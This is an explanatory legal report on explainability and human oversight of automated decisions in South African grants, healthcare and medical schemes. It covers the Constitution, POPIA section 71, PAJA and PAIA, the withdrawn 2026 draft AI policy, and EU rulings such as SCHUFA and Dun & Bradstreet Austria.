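# Explainability and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in South African Public Services and Healthcare

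## Automated decisions in South Africa and the law that applies to them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces, wholly or in part. In South Africa, such decisions can determine who receives a social grant, which patient gets a further test and which doctor has to answer questions about billing. The national government has been working since 2024 on a policy for artificial intelligence (AI) that would cover many of these decisions, but it does not have one yet. The country has a Constitution with an enforceable Bill of Rights, and three general statutes on personal information, administrative fairness and access to records.

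Three invented cases give an idea of the range.

An unemployed woman applies for a monthly grant that is open only to people below an income limit. Software retrieves the total paid into her bank account that month. Money her brother sent for school shoes takes the total over the limit. The system declines her application before any official has looked at it.

A man with a cough has a chest X-ray at a public clinic. Software gives the image a score from 0 to 100 for signs of tuberculosis, and a nurse sends everyone above a cut-off for a laboratory test. His image scores just below the cut-off, so he goes home without the test.

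A medical scheme, a form of private health insurance, runs doctors' claims through a program that compares each practice with others of the same kind. One doctor bills for far more long consultations than her peers, so her practice goes on a list for the scheme's investigators. She may be overcharging, or most of her patients may be old, and the billing pattern would be the same in both cases.

### Rules, statistical models and generative AI

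The grant check is a fixed rule written in advance. If an applicant's deposits for the month exceed the limit, the computer declines the application. The same figures always give the same result, and anyone who has the rule and the figures can redo the calculation by hand, which makes mistakes easy to locate. Mistakes can still be common, because a rule that wrongly counts a brother's gift as income does so for every applicant in the country who receives one.

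The X-ray software is a statistical model. Developers collected images from patients whose diagnosis they already knew, and an algorithm adjusted a large set of numbers until the scores it produced matched those diagnoses as closely as possible. The finished model uses those numbers to score new images, not rules that someone wrote to describe what tuberculosis looks like. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) also distinguishes traditional programs, which follow predefined rules, from machine learning, which finds patterns in observed examples.

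A score leads to a decision only once someone chooses a cut-off. If the clinic lowers it, the nurse finds more of the sick but also sends more healthy people for a test they don't need. If the clinic raises it, laboratory costs fall, but more people like the man with the cough go home untreated. This is a choice about money and harm, even if it is made in a settings menu. Statistical models also differ in how easily people can follow them. A person can work through a model with four inputs and published weights by hand, but not a deep neural network, which passes an image through many layers of such calculations. The department accepted in the draft that simpler models such as decision trees may be preferable where people need to follow the reasoning.

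Generative AI produces new text, images or code in response to a request. The language models behind chatbots are trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. None of the three cases needs a language model, but an agency could easily add one to each, to write the letter telling the woman her application failed, summarise the man's file, or draft the investigator's note on the doctor. The characteristic failure of these models is hallucination, which means producing false statements that read fluently. Unlike a faulty fixed rule, which gives a wrong answer, a language model can give a well-written but entirely invented justification for an answer that came from somewhere else, and the person who receives the letter has no way to notice.

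### Deciding, recommending and sorting

A system's power over people depends more on where an institution puts it in the decision process than on the technique it uses. The grant software makes decisions that take effect unless somebody later reverses them. The X-ray software only makes recommendations, since the nurse could send the man for a test despite his score. Human oversight depends on whether nurses actually do this, and a nurse with a full waiting room may rarely do so.

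The claims program only sorts cases for attention, but this can do more harm than institutions tend to suggest. As a hypothetical example, suppose the scheme screens 10,000 practices, of which 100 are cheating. The program catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, which is 495. Investigators therefore receive a list of 575 practices, 86% of which are honest. The program performs well by most standards, but cheating is so rare that even a small error rate among honest practices produces more false flags than true ones. Investigators can safely use the list as a place to start looking, but if they treat a flag as evidence of guilt and stop payment because of it, they will be wrong about six times in seven.

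Sorting also harms people at the bottom of the list. If a hospital uses software to order a queue, a patient at the bottom waits without having received a refusal that he could challenge.

The draft policy from the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies described AI as aiming at agents that either make decisions autonomously or help humans make them, so it would have covered both kinds of system. But the same definition refers to agents that can learn, model data and make predictions, and the grant check does none of these things. On a narrow reading, the policy would have excluded the grant check, which is the crudest of the three systems and the only one with no human involved. Other phrases in the passage ("software-based and algorithm-driven") are broad enough to include it. The existing statutes do not depend on the word AI, so they mostly avoid this problem and can apply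 to a wrongly refused grant whether a neural network or a spreadsheet produced the refusal.

### The constitutional rights

The Bill of Rights, chapter 2 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996*, binds every organ of state under section 8. It also binds private persons and companies so far as a particular right can sensibly apply to them. The grant agency and the public clinic therefore have to comply with all of it. Whether the medical scheme has to comply depends on the right in question.

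Section 27 bears most directly on the first two people's cases. It gives everyone the right of access to health care services and to social security, including appropriate social assistance for those who cannot support themselves and their dependants. The state must take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to realise these rights progressively, so neither right entitles a person to a particular grant or test on demand. Government therefore has a respectable argument for automation, because a cheap check that keeps out people who don't qualify leaves more money for those who do. That argument fails where the check itself is unreasonable, for instance because it regularly counts gifts as income and nobody corrects the errors.

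Section 9 prohibits the state and private persons from unfairly discriminating, directly or indirectly, on grounds that include race, gender, age, disability and language. The ban on indirect discrimination is important for statistical models because a model that has never had access to anyone's race can still produce scores that correlate closely with it, for example through home address or the hospital where an X-ray was taken. Discrimination on a listed ground is presumed unfair until someone establishes that it is fair. In practice the institution that chose the software will have to establish this, which is difficult if it bought the software from a vendor and never measured how the scores differ between groups.

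The right to privacy in section 14 includes protection against searches of one's property and intrusion into one's communications. The list is open-ended, so the right probably also covers searches of bank records. Under section 36, this right, like others, may be limited only by a law of general application, and the limitation must be reasonable and justifiable in an open and democratic society. One relevant factor is whether less restrictive means would achieve the purpose. For the grant check, this raises the question of why the agency needs the deposit figures if the bank could simply confirm whether they exceeded the threshold.

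Under section 10 of the Constitution, everyone has inherent dignity and the right to have it respected and protected. This right is harder to turn into a requirement for software. A refusal with nobody to talk to arguably treats an applicant as less than a person, but a quick automatic answer arguably respects her more than a day in a queue to see an official who may be rude. Dignity will probably matter most in interpreting the other rights.

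The last two rights concern what people can find out and contest. Section 32 gives everyone access to any information the state holds, and to information anyone else holds if they need it to exercise or protect a right. The grant applicant can therefore ask the agency for information without giving a purpose, while the doctor has to show the scheme why she needs it. Section 33 requires administrative action to be lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair, and entitles anyone whose rights such action has harmed to written reasons. It also required Parliament to pass a law that gives effect to these rights, provides for review by a court or an independent tribunal, and promotes an efficient administration. People who defend automated decisions as efficient can therefore cite the Constitution in support, but the same subsection requires the law to give effect to the rights to fairness and reasons.

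The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies included all of these sections in a list of rights that AI "must not be used to violate". The rights concerning life, slavery, citizenship, property, housing and access to courts appear only in a second list, of rights that AI may be used to advance. The passage doesn't explain the split, and access to courts is a strange omission from the first list because someone contesting an automated refusal may need that right. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the draft as anchored in the Constitution, which is fair as a statement of intent. The omissions would have made no legal difference, because section 8 binds the state to the whole Bill of Rights whatever a policy contains.

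### POPIA, PAJA and PAIA

The Protection of Personal Information Act 4 of 2013 (POPIA) is South Africa's data protection law. It sets the conditions under which a "responsible party" (the body that decides why and how to process personal information) may handle information about a "data subject" (the person concerned). Section 71 restricts certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The Information Regulator, an independent body that answers to the National Assembly, enforces POPIA against public and private bodies.

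The Promotion of Administrative Justice Act 3 of 2000 (PAJA) gives effect to section 33 of the Constitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Law and Policy* page on the Act. It requires those who take administrative action to follow a fair procedure and to give reasons on request. PAJA has no regulator, so a person who objects to a decision asks a court to review it, which costs money and takes time.

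The Promotion of Access to Information Act 2 of 2000 (PAIA) gives effect to section 32 of the Constitution. It gives people a right of access to records that public and private bodies hold, and the Information Regulator enforces it. Because the right covers only records, an applicant can use PAIA to see the rule behind a refusal only if someone has written the rule down.

Under either Act, the Regulator can investigate a complaint, issue a binding notice ordering the body concerned to comply, and fine it up to R10 million, according to Acts Online's *Information Regulator Escalates Formal Enforcement Under POPIA and PAIA* (2026). The Regulator dates from December 2016, and POPIA's enforcement provisions had been in operation for five years by 31 August 2026 (Polity, 2026).

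The woman whose grant application failed could in principle use all three Acts. She could request the agency's records of the income rule under PAIA, ask for reasons under PAJA, and complain to the Regulator under POPIA about the use of her bank data. She would then be following three procedures before two kinds of authority to deal with one refusal. The doctor has a different problem, because it is debatable how far PAJA applies to a private scheme. The man with the cough may have the worst position of the three, because he may never learn that software scored his X-ray, and would then be unlikely to ask for reasons.

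The department's draft barely explained how these laws fit together. Its passage on related legislation includes POPIA, PAIA, the Copyright Act, the Patents Act and the Films and Publications Act, but omits PAJA, the statute under which a refused applicant can demand reasons. The list is expressly incomplete, so the omission may be only an oversight, but it is surprising in a document about decisions that government itself would make.

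### The national AI policy, 2024 to 2026

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a National AI Policy Framework in August 2024 and received 32 submissions on it. In February 2026 it told Parliament's communications committee that it expected to complete the policy in the 2027/28 financial year (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed*). Cabinet approved a draft on 25 March 2026, in a process combined with a special sitting on 1 April. The minister, Solly Malatsi, published the draft in the Government Gazette on 10 April for public comment until 10 June.

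The 86-page draft named health care, education and agriculture as three critical sectors for AI, and treated public administration as a way to advance all three. It also proposed that high-impact decisions should be explainable and subject to human oversight. A high-impact decision is roughly one that seriously affects someone's rights, livelihood, health or safety, though South African law has no fixed definition of the term.

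The draft policy would not have become law even if Cabinet had adopted it immediately. In an explanatory note, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies called the draft a work in progress and said it had left some wording "purposefully open-ended" so that industry and experts could help define the terms. It presented the policy as a basis for regulations and perhaps, later, legislation. Elsewhere, the department wrote that the guidelines "must be followed", which is hard to reconcile with the note. Hospitals and medical schemes would have had no new legal duty until Parliament or a regulator took a further step. The plan was to finalise the policy in 2025/26, but that financial year had ended ten days before the draft came out.

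Then the news outlet News24 discovered that several of the academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. The draft had as many as six hallucinated references, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and that the lapse showed why "vigilant human oversight over the use of artificial intelligence is critical" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

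The episode is a better illustration than the minister may have intended, because the draft had human oversight in the formal sense. Officials wrote it, an acting director-general signed the foreword, Cabinet approved it and the minister signed the notice. Any of them could have stopped it, but the false references still reached the Gazette, where a journalist checked them and found the problem. Invented references are a good reason to distrust the research behind a document, but they are much weaker evidence against its proposals. A duty to explain a refused grant isn't a bad idea just because someone cited a non-existent journal to support it.

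Formally withdrawing the draft AI policy took longer than the draft had lasted. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported Cabinet's approval on 5 June, and the formal notice appeared in the Gazette of 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments. Most accounts nevertheless date the withdrawal to 26 April.

Malatsi meanwhile set up an independent panel of experts to review the draft. In late May, the plan was to get a new version to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, according to *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (Reuters, 2026). By September, the minister was promising it for March, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). At the end of October, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the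 redraft should reach Cabinet by March 2027, about four months later than planned in May, with public comment only after that. *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) confirmed that the text will stay unpublished until Cabinet approves it for comment.

In November 2026, the officials responsible for redrafting the AI policy told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it, and MPs considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, as *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 24 November. Unlike the policy, an Act could impose duties directly and attach penalties to them, but it was still only a proposal. On 1 December, *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules in* (Whitehead, 2026) still described the policy as forthcoming.

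The duties of explainability and human oversight proposed in the withdrawn draft do not currently bind any agency, hospital or medical scheme in South Africa. The Constitution, POPIA, PAJA and PAIA already bind them, and apply to decisions that involve software as they do to any others. *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation* (Olorunju, 2026) argues that the country lacks uniformity and coherence among its laws more than it lacks laws, with several bodies claiming overlapping jurisdiction. The three procedures open to one refused grant applicant suggest that this is about right.

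The Information Regulator continued to enforce the older statutes while the AI policy's formal withdrawal was pending. It issued an enforcement notice under POPIA to Central Johannesburg TVET, a public vocational college, on 20 May 2026, and one under PAIA to the mining company Sibanye Stillwater on 2 June. The Regulator's listing does not connect either notice with automated decisions.

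## Automated decisions under data protection law

Section 71 of South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013), or POPIA, restricts automated decisions directly, but it covers fewer of them than its heading ("Automated decision making") suggests. Section 71(1) applies only where all of these conditions hold:

1. There is a decision about a data subject.
2. The decision has legal consequences for the data subject, or affects them to a substantial degree.
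3. The decision rests solely on the automated processing of personal information.
4. The purpose of the processing is to provide a profile of the data subject.

Three hypothetical systems at a grant agency show how much each condition matters. The first predicts each applicant's reliability by comparing her with past applicants, then recommends approval or refusal. A clerk confirms 400 recommendations a day without opening a file. The second checks each applicant's identity number against the government payroll and refuses anyone listed there. The third scores current grant recipients for fraud risk and sends the highest-scoring files to investigators, who decide what to do next.

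### Decisions with serious effects

POPIA does not define "decision". Refusing a grant counts as one under any interpretation, whether a clerk confirms the refusal or the payroll match produces it. It is harder to say whether the fraud score counts, because the software only selects which files an investigator opens and does not itself end anyone's grant.

The nearest authority is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA. It concerns article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts solely automated decisions in terms similar to section 71. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed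 her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the inputs and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Treating the score as mere preparation would also have left people like OQ unable to get an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it would have made no decision, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

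Under that approach, the fraud score is a decision if it largely determines what happens next, as it does when the agency suspends payment whenever the software flags a file. If investigators read each file first and close most of them without action, the score probably isn't a decision in this sense.

South African courts do not have to follow the CJEU, but the Constitution allows them to consider foreign law when they interpret the Bill of Rights. One of POPIA's stated purposes is also to set conditions for processing "in harmony with international standards". Courts would still have reason to be cautious about borrowing this ruling, because the CJEU relied partly on a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the GDPR) under which a decision "may include a measure", and POPIA has nothing like it. The CJEU was also worried that where two companies were involved, a person might not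 get the information from either. That problem does not arise when a grant agency scores its own recipients, though it could if the agency buys the scores from a vendor.

A refused grant easily meets the condition about effects, because the European guidance discussed in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* (Novazi, 2025) lists entitlement to social benefits as an example of a legal effect. An investigation doesn't change anyone's entitlement, so to meet the condition the fraud score would have to affect recipients "to a substantial degree". Novazi found no South African judgment on that phrase, and asks whether the test should be subjective or objective. A purely subjective test seems unworkable, because the agency has to know whether section 71 applies before it hears from anyone. An objective test can still allow for people's circumstances, for example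 by recognising that a month without payment may leave someone who lives on the grant without food but only inconvenience someone with savings. Alkalay, in *The regulation of automated decision making and profiling*, wants the Information Regulator to consider the cumulative effect of small decisions too, which would help a recipient whom the software flags every few months.

### "Solely" automated

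The obvious way to avoid section 71 is to have a clerk confirm every recommendation without reading it. On a literal interpretation, the decision is then not solely automated, because a person took part. Novazi warns that organisations can use this kind of nominal oversight to escape the section. Doing so would require few staff, since one clerk can confirm 400 decisions a day.

Section 71(1) covers a decision "based solely" on automated processing, and the better reading of that phrase looks at what the decision rests on. A clerk who has read nothing adds no basis of her own, so her click is only a step in the procedure, like printing the letter. The European guidance that Novazi cites supports this reading. It requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Whether that person has enough information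 and time should count as well. A clerk who handles 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so she could not review them properly even if she had full power to overrule the software.

Proving that the clerk is not really making the decisions is a separate problem. If she has followed the recommendation in all of 100,000 cases, she is probably not deciding anything, though she would also rarely depart from a very accurate score. Logs that show whether she opened the documents would be better evidence, but the agency has them, not the refused applicant.

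SCHUFA is of limited help on this point because the CJEU did not have to decide how much a human must do. Everyone involved accepted that SCHUFA's activity was profiling, and the German court's question assumed that the decision was automated. The judgment does offer another route to the same result, which is to treat the score itself as the decision. The software produced the score before the clerk handled the file, so her click cannot make it any less automated.

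The payroll match is fairly clearly solely automated, because nobody looks at the case before the refusal. The agency's appeals office does not change this, because an appeal comes after the decision. A chance to make representations is also one of the safeguards that section 71(3) requires for certain solely automated decisions, so offering it can hardly stop a decision from being solely automated. The official who wrote the matching rule does not count as human involvement either, because people write the rules or choose the training data for all software.

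### The profile requirement

The payroll match nevertheless probably falls outside section 71, because it looks up one fact and does not seem to build a profile. The section requires processing "intended to provide a profile" of the person, which may cover performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability, location, health, preferences and conduct. The clerk's software predicts reliability and the fraud score predicts conduct, so both meet this requirement.

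Alkalay uses the example of a camera that measures a driver's average speed over a stretch of road to show the difference between automated decisions made with and without a profile. The system can fine the driver for speeding without a profile. If it also assessed the driver's conduct over time and used the result to set the size of the fine, it would be applying a profile. Alkalay concludes that automated decisions made without a profile fall outside section 71(1). Alkalay also argues that Burns and Burger-Smidt, who wrote a commentary on POPIA, misread the section as a ban on creating profiles at all. The wording supports Alkalay on both points. An agency that builds a profile but never uses it to make a decision has not subjected anyone to a decision.

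Section 71 requires a profile, while article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, "including profiling", whether or not they involve a profile. This is probably the most important difference between the two provisions. If a woman in Germany and a woman in South Africa were both automatically refused benefits because of a payroll match, the woman in Germany could rely on article 22, but the woman in South Africa probably could not rely on section 71.

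Novazi treats the list of performance at work, creditworthiness and so on as examples of decisions that affect people substantially. Grammatically, the list describes the profile, so it does not indicate how serious an effect has to be. The applicant can, however, use the list to argue for a broad reading of "profile", because POPIA does not define the term and the word "including" suggests that the listed matters are only examples. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including her economic situation. A court that borrowed this definition could find that software evaluates a woman's economic situation when it adds up her bank deposits and classifies her as not poor enough for a grant.

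That argument is plausible for a bank check but hard to sustain for a payroll match. In both cases, the agency would reply, fairly, that it intended to verify eligibility and not to profile anyone. Section 71 therefore protects people least against crude fixed rules, and the withdrawn AI policy had the same weakness.

POPIA covers database matching under the term "information matching programme", which it defines as a comparison of records on ten or more people with other records on ten or more people, to produce or verify information that may be used to take action about someone. An agency needs the Regulator's authorisation before using identity numbers for a purpose other than the one intended at collection, if it aims to link them to information that other bodies process. Anyone who processes information about unlawful conduct on behalf of third parties, as a fraud-detection vendor might,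 needs the same authorisation. The Regulator has four weeks to say whether it will investigate in detail, and then up to 13 weeks to do so. If it misses these deadlines, the applicant may presume a favourable decision and proceed. This process takes place before the system runs, and it does not give a hearing or an explanation to people the system later refuses.

She can still use POPIA's general conditions, which apply to all processing of personal information. Under section 16, the agency must take reasonably practicable steps to keep its information complete, accurate and not misleading. If she is on the payroll list only because a school where she once worked never removed her name, she can ask for a correction under section 24. If the correction affects a decision, the agency must tell others who received the wrong information, where reasonably practicable, but section 24 does not require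 the agency to take the decision again. To have the refusal reversed, she would normally need to use administrative law.

### A prohibition or a right to object

The system with the clerk is the most likely of the three to fall under section 71(1). Suppose it refuses 10,000 people and 50 of them object. If the section is a prohibition, all 10,000 refusals are unlawful unless an exception applies. If the section only gives people a right to object, the agency has to justify 50 refusals and the other 9,950 stand, many of them because the applicants didn't know that software had made the decision.

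Novazi thinks the wording allows both readings and prefers a prohibition, since it protects people who don't know enough to object. The preference is sensible, but the ambiguity comes largely from a misquotation. Novazi quotes section 71 as providing that a data subject "shall have the right not to be subject to" such decisions, which is close to the wording of GDPR article 22. Parliament actually enacted that a data subject "may not be subject to" them. Alkalay calls this clearly prohibitive and sees no need for further analysis.

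The strongest support for the other reading is section 5(g), which Alkalay does not discuss on this point. It lists a right not to be subject to these decisions "under certain circumstances" among the rights of data subjects. But the same list has separate rights to object to processing, and section 11(3) sets out when people can exercise them. Parliament evidently knew how to create a right to object, and it put no such procedure in section 71. It also used "may not" for other bans that apply without an objection, such as section 72's ban on transferring personal information abroad. Enforcement doesn't depend on an objection either, since any person can complain to the Regulator about a breach of section 71, and the Regulator can investigate on its own initiative.

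SCHUFA strengthens the case. The CJEU held that article 22, although worded as a "right", is a prohibition in principle that individuals do not have to invoke. It would be odd if the firmer wording of South Africa's section 71 had a weaker effect. Novazi suggests a blended approach, in which the law both restricts automated decisions and lets people contest them. Section 71 already works roughly like this, because it prohibits the decisions and, under one of the exceptions, requires that people be given a chance to make representations.

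### The exceptions and their safeguards

Section 71(2) contains an exception for contracts and another for decisions governed by a law or code of conduct.

The contract exception covers decisions made in connection with entering into or carrying out a contract. Such a decision is lawful if the data subject got what she requested under the contract, or if the responsible party has taken "appropriate measures" to protect her legitimate interests. A bank can therefore use software alone to approve a loan without special safeguards, but it needs safeguards to refuse one this way. The exception is looser than the GDPR's, which requires the automated decision to be necessary for the contract.

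The exception for laws and codes of conduct applies only if the law or code itself specifies appropriate measures to protect data subjects. A code of conduct is a set of binding rules that the Regulator issues under POPIA for a particular sector, activity or class of bodies.

Section 71(2) does not include consent as an exception. Novazi lists explicit consent among the section's grounds, but only the GDPR has that ground. A grant agency therefore cannot make these refusals lawful by adding a consent tick-box to its application form. Ticking the box could still weaken an applicant's case if she later sues for damages under section 99, because consent is one of the agency's defences.

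Under section 71(3), the appropriate measures must give the data subject an opportunity to make representations about the decision. They must also require the responsible party to provide "sufficient information about the underlying logic" of the processing for her to do so. However, the subsection expressly concerns the measures "referred to in subsection (2)(a)(ii)", the contract exception. Alkalay writes that the same measures apply under both exceptions, but the cross-reference rules this out.

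Leipsig, in *Regulating Automated Decision-Making* (2024), reads the subsection correctly and then looks for the content of the measures under a law or code, but there is none. Section 71(2)(b) leads to section 60(4), which requires a code to specify measures to protect people from automated decisions "as referred to in section 71", so the reference is circular.

| Basis for the decision | Minimum safeguards under POPIA | Minimum safeguards under GDPR article 22 |
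|---|---|---|
| Contract | Representations and information about the logic, unless the data subject's request was met | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a right to contest |
| Law or, in South Africa, a code of conduct | Whatever appropriate measures the law or code specifies | Suitable measures in the law, including at least the rights that apply to contracts |
| Consent | No exception | The same as for contracts |

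A grant applicant has no contract with the state, so an agency that uses software to refuse a grant can rely only on the exception for laws and codes. The agency has to do what its own legislation or code specifies, which might be less than what is required of a bank that uses software to refuse a loan. The bank has to tell the customer about the logic and let her respond. She can also apply to another bank, while the grant applicant has no other agency to turn to.

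An agency can rely on the exception only if a law or code specifies "appropriate" measures to protect applicants from automated decisions. An Act that only creates a grant and lists who qualifies does not do this, so the prohibition applies unless another law or code specifies the measures. Public bodies may therefore be worse placed than banks in this respect, since a bank can adopt appropriate measures itself. A court could reasonably look to section 71(3) to decide what "appropriate" means, even though the subsection does not apply directly. On that reading, a law that let a computer refuse people without information or a hearing would fall short.

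The CJEU faced almost the same problem, because the minimum safeguards in article 22(3) of the GDPR also apply only to decisions based on contract or consent, and not to those that national law authorises. In SCHUFA, the court nevertheless held that an authorising law must give people at least the rights to human intervention, to express their point of view and to challenge the decision. The law must also oblige the organisation to use appropriate statistical procedures, minimise errors and prevent discrimination. The court took much of this from a recital. A South African court could reach a similar result, but this is less certain because it would have to rely on the word "appropriate" in POPIA and the constitutional rights behind it.

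Even the contract safeguards in section 71(3) do not include human intervention. A customer may make representations, but the subsection does not require a person to read them. Under section 71, human involvement matters only because it can take a decision outside the prohibition. Agencies therefore have a reason to involve a person, but the section does not require that person's involvement to be useful. The withdrawn draft policy's duty of human oversight could have addressed this, depending on how government defined it.

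The Regulator could deal with part of the problem without waiting for Parliament, because section 61 allows it to issue a code on its own initiative after consulting those affected. A code for bodies that pay social grants could require them to give each refused applicant the information and the hearing that a bank's customer already gets.

### Whether POPIA implies a right to an explanation

POPIA contains no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. Novazi accepts this, but argues that one can be inferred from several provisions together. Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

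1. Under sections 5(g) and 71(1), people have a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions.
2. They cannot use this right unless they know that a decision was automated and have some idea how it came about.
3. Sections 18 and 23 show that POPIA is meant to give people notice of, and access to, what others do with their information.
4. Section 71(3) shows that people need information about the logic in order to contest a decision, and this need is the same whatever the legal basis of the decision.
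5. POPIA should therefore be read as requiring an explanation whenever an automated decision seriously affects someone.

The first premise is true, but the right covers only the decisions described in section 71(1). It does not help someone who was refused because of a payroll match, or whose case a competent official actually considered.

The second premise is Leipsig's main concern, and it is hard to dispute as a practical matter. Its legal force depends on whether section 71 is a prohibition. If the section took effect only when people objected, a duty to tell them about the automation would be nearly indispensable. If it is a prohibition, the agency has to comply whether or not anyone notices, and the Regulator can enforce compliance. Novazi's preferred reading therefore removes part of the case for the implied right, but not all of it, because the Regulator still has to find out about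 breaches, and most of its information is likely to come from complaints.

Novazi claims too much on the third premise. According to Novazi, section 71(3) of POPIA, together with sections 16, 17 and 18, requires organisations to tell people that automated decision-making exists, how it works and what its consequences may be. Those are requirements of articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR. Section 16 of POPIA covers the accuracy of information, and section 17 covers keeping documentation. Section 18 does require organisations to notify people, but about such things as what information they are collecting, why, and what happens if a person refuses to supply it. Leipsig found no duty in section 18 or section 71 to notify people of automated decisions.

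Section 18 supports a better argument than the one Novazi makes. After a list of specific items, section 18(1)(h) requires the agency to provide "any further information" necessary to make the processing reasonable in the circumstances. It introduces its examples with "such as", so they aren't exhaustive. If software alone will decide whether a person can buy food next month, telling her so is arguably necessary for the processing to be reasonable. But this notice is due when the agency collects the information, or soon afterwards, so the agency could use it to warn her that software will decide, but not to explain a later refusal. The duty also has exceptions, including where compliance isn't reasonably practicable or where she has agreed not to be notified.

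After a decision, a data subject can use section 23 to ask, free of charge, whether an organisation holds information about her. She can then request the record or a description of it, in a generally understandable form, along with the identity of third parties who have had access to it. A reliability score is information about her, so she should be able to get it and the data that went into it. But the software's weights and cut-off are not information about her, so she might learn that she scored 31 out of 100 without learning why, or why that score led to refusal. Under section 14(3), an organisation that used a record to make a decision about someone must keep it long enough for her to request it, and Alkalay thinks this plausibly extends to profiles.

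The fourth premise is the strongest. For refused contracts, section 71(3)(b) effectively gives a right to an explanation without calling it one, and Alkalay calls this right "undeniable". The person must be given enough information to make representations. If the unpaid debt in a customer's file belongs to a cousin with the same name, for example, she can point out the error only if she knows that the debt counted against her, and a general leaflet on credit scoring would not tell her that. The information must also concern the logic of processing "the information relating to him or her", which again suggests that the explanation must address the individual case.

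Section 71(3) is expressly tied to contracts, so it does not support an implied right to explanation for every automated decision. For decisions under a law or code, the word "appropriate" leaves room to argue for an explanation. For decisions outside section 71(1), the argument has no basis in the text, even if there are good policy reasons for it. Novazi also recommends that Parliament add an explicit right to explanation, which would be less urgent if the implied right were secure.

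### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and trade secrets

SCHUFA had left open how much information people can demand about an automated decision, as the law firm Arthur Cox noted in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The answer came in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). (Novazi relies on this judgment but dates it to March 2024; the court gave it on 27 February 2025.)

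A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment was made, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score, but that score showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment. An Austrian court held in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company did not have to provide any more information.

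The Vienna court that heard CK's challenge appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also list other scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check this information.

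The CJEU found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and what result it reached. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the purpose of the explanation is to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

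Section 71(3)(b) of POPIA has the same purpose, so this reasoning transfers more easily than most of SCHUFA. "Sufficient information" for making representations can hardly mean a formula that the customer cannot follow. The word "actually" is also useful, because CK's case shows that a company can give an explanation that is easy to understand but inconsistent with what its software did. The important difference is the legal source. The CJEU based the right on the right of access in article 15 of the GDPR, which expressly includes the logic of automated decisions. Section 23 of POPIA has no such words, so in South Africa the right has to come from section 71 and is subject to that section's limits.

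According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the GDPR judgment also requires a company that believes the information includes a trade secret to tell an authority or court, which then balances the interests involved. The company therefore can't refuse disclosure on its own assessment, but the customer doesn't automatically see the secret. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, concludes that laws that automatically shield trade secrets from disclosure should be revised.

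In South Africa, whether an organisation can withhold information about an automated decision as a trade secret depends on which section of POPIA a person uses. An organisation can refuse an access request under section 23 on the grounds listed in PAIA, which include trade secrets, but it must still disclose any information those grounds don't cover. Section 71(3)(b) contains no such limitation. A bank relying on the contract exception must provide sufficient information, and if its software vendor won't allow this, the bank presumably cannot use the exception. An agency buying scoring software would be wise to settle in the purchase contract what it may tell applicants.

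### Exclusions and exemptions for public bodies

A public body may also try to avoid section 71 by arguing that POPIA, or part of it, does not apply. The widest exclusion, section 6(1)(c), exempts from the whole Act any processing by or for a public body that involves national security, defence or public safety, or that aims to prevent, detect or investigate crime. This exclusion applies only to the extent that legislation has established adequate safeguards for the information.

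A grant agency might invoke this exclusion for its fraud score, since fraud is an offence. It would then have to identify legislation with adequate safeguards, and a general power to combat fraud might not be enough. The exclusion fits ordinary eligibility checks much less well, because someone whose income is above the limit commits no offence by applying. An agency that calls every check fraud prevention is using the term too broadly.

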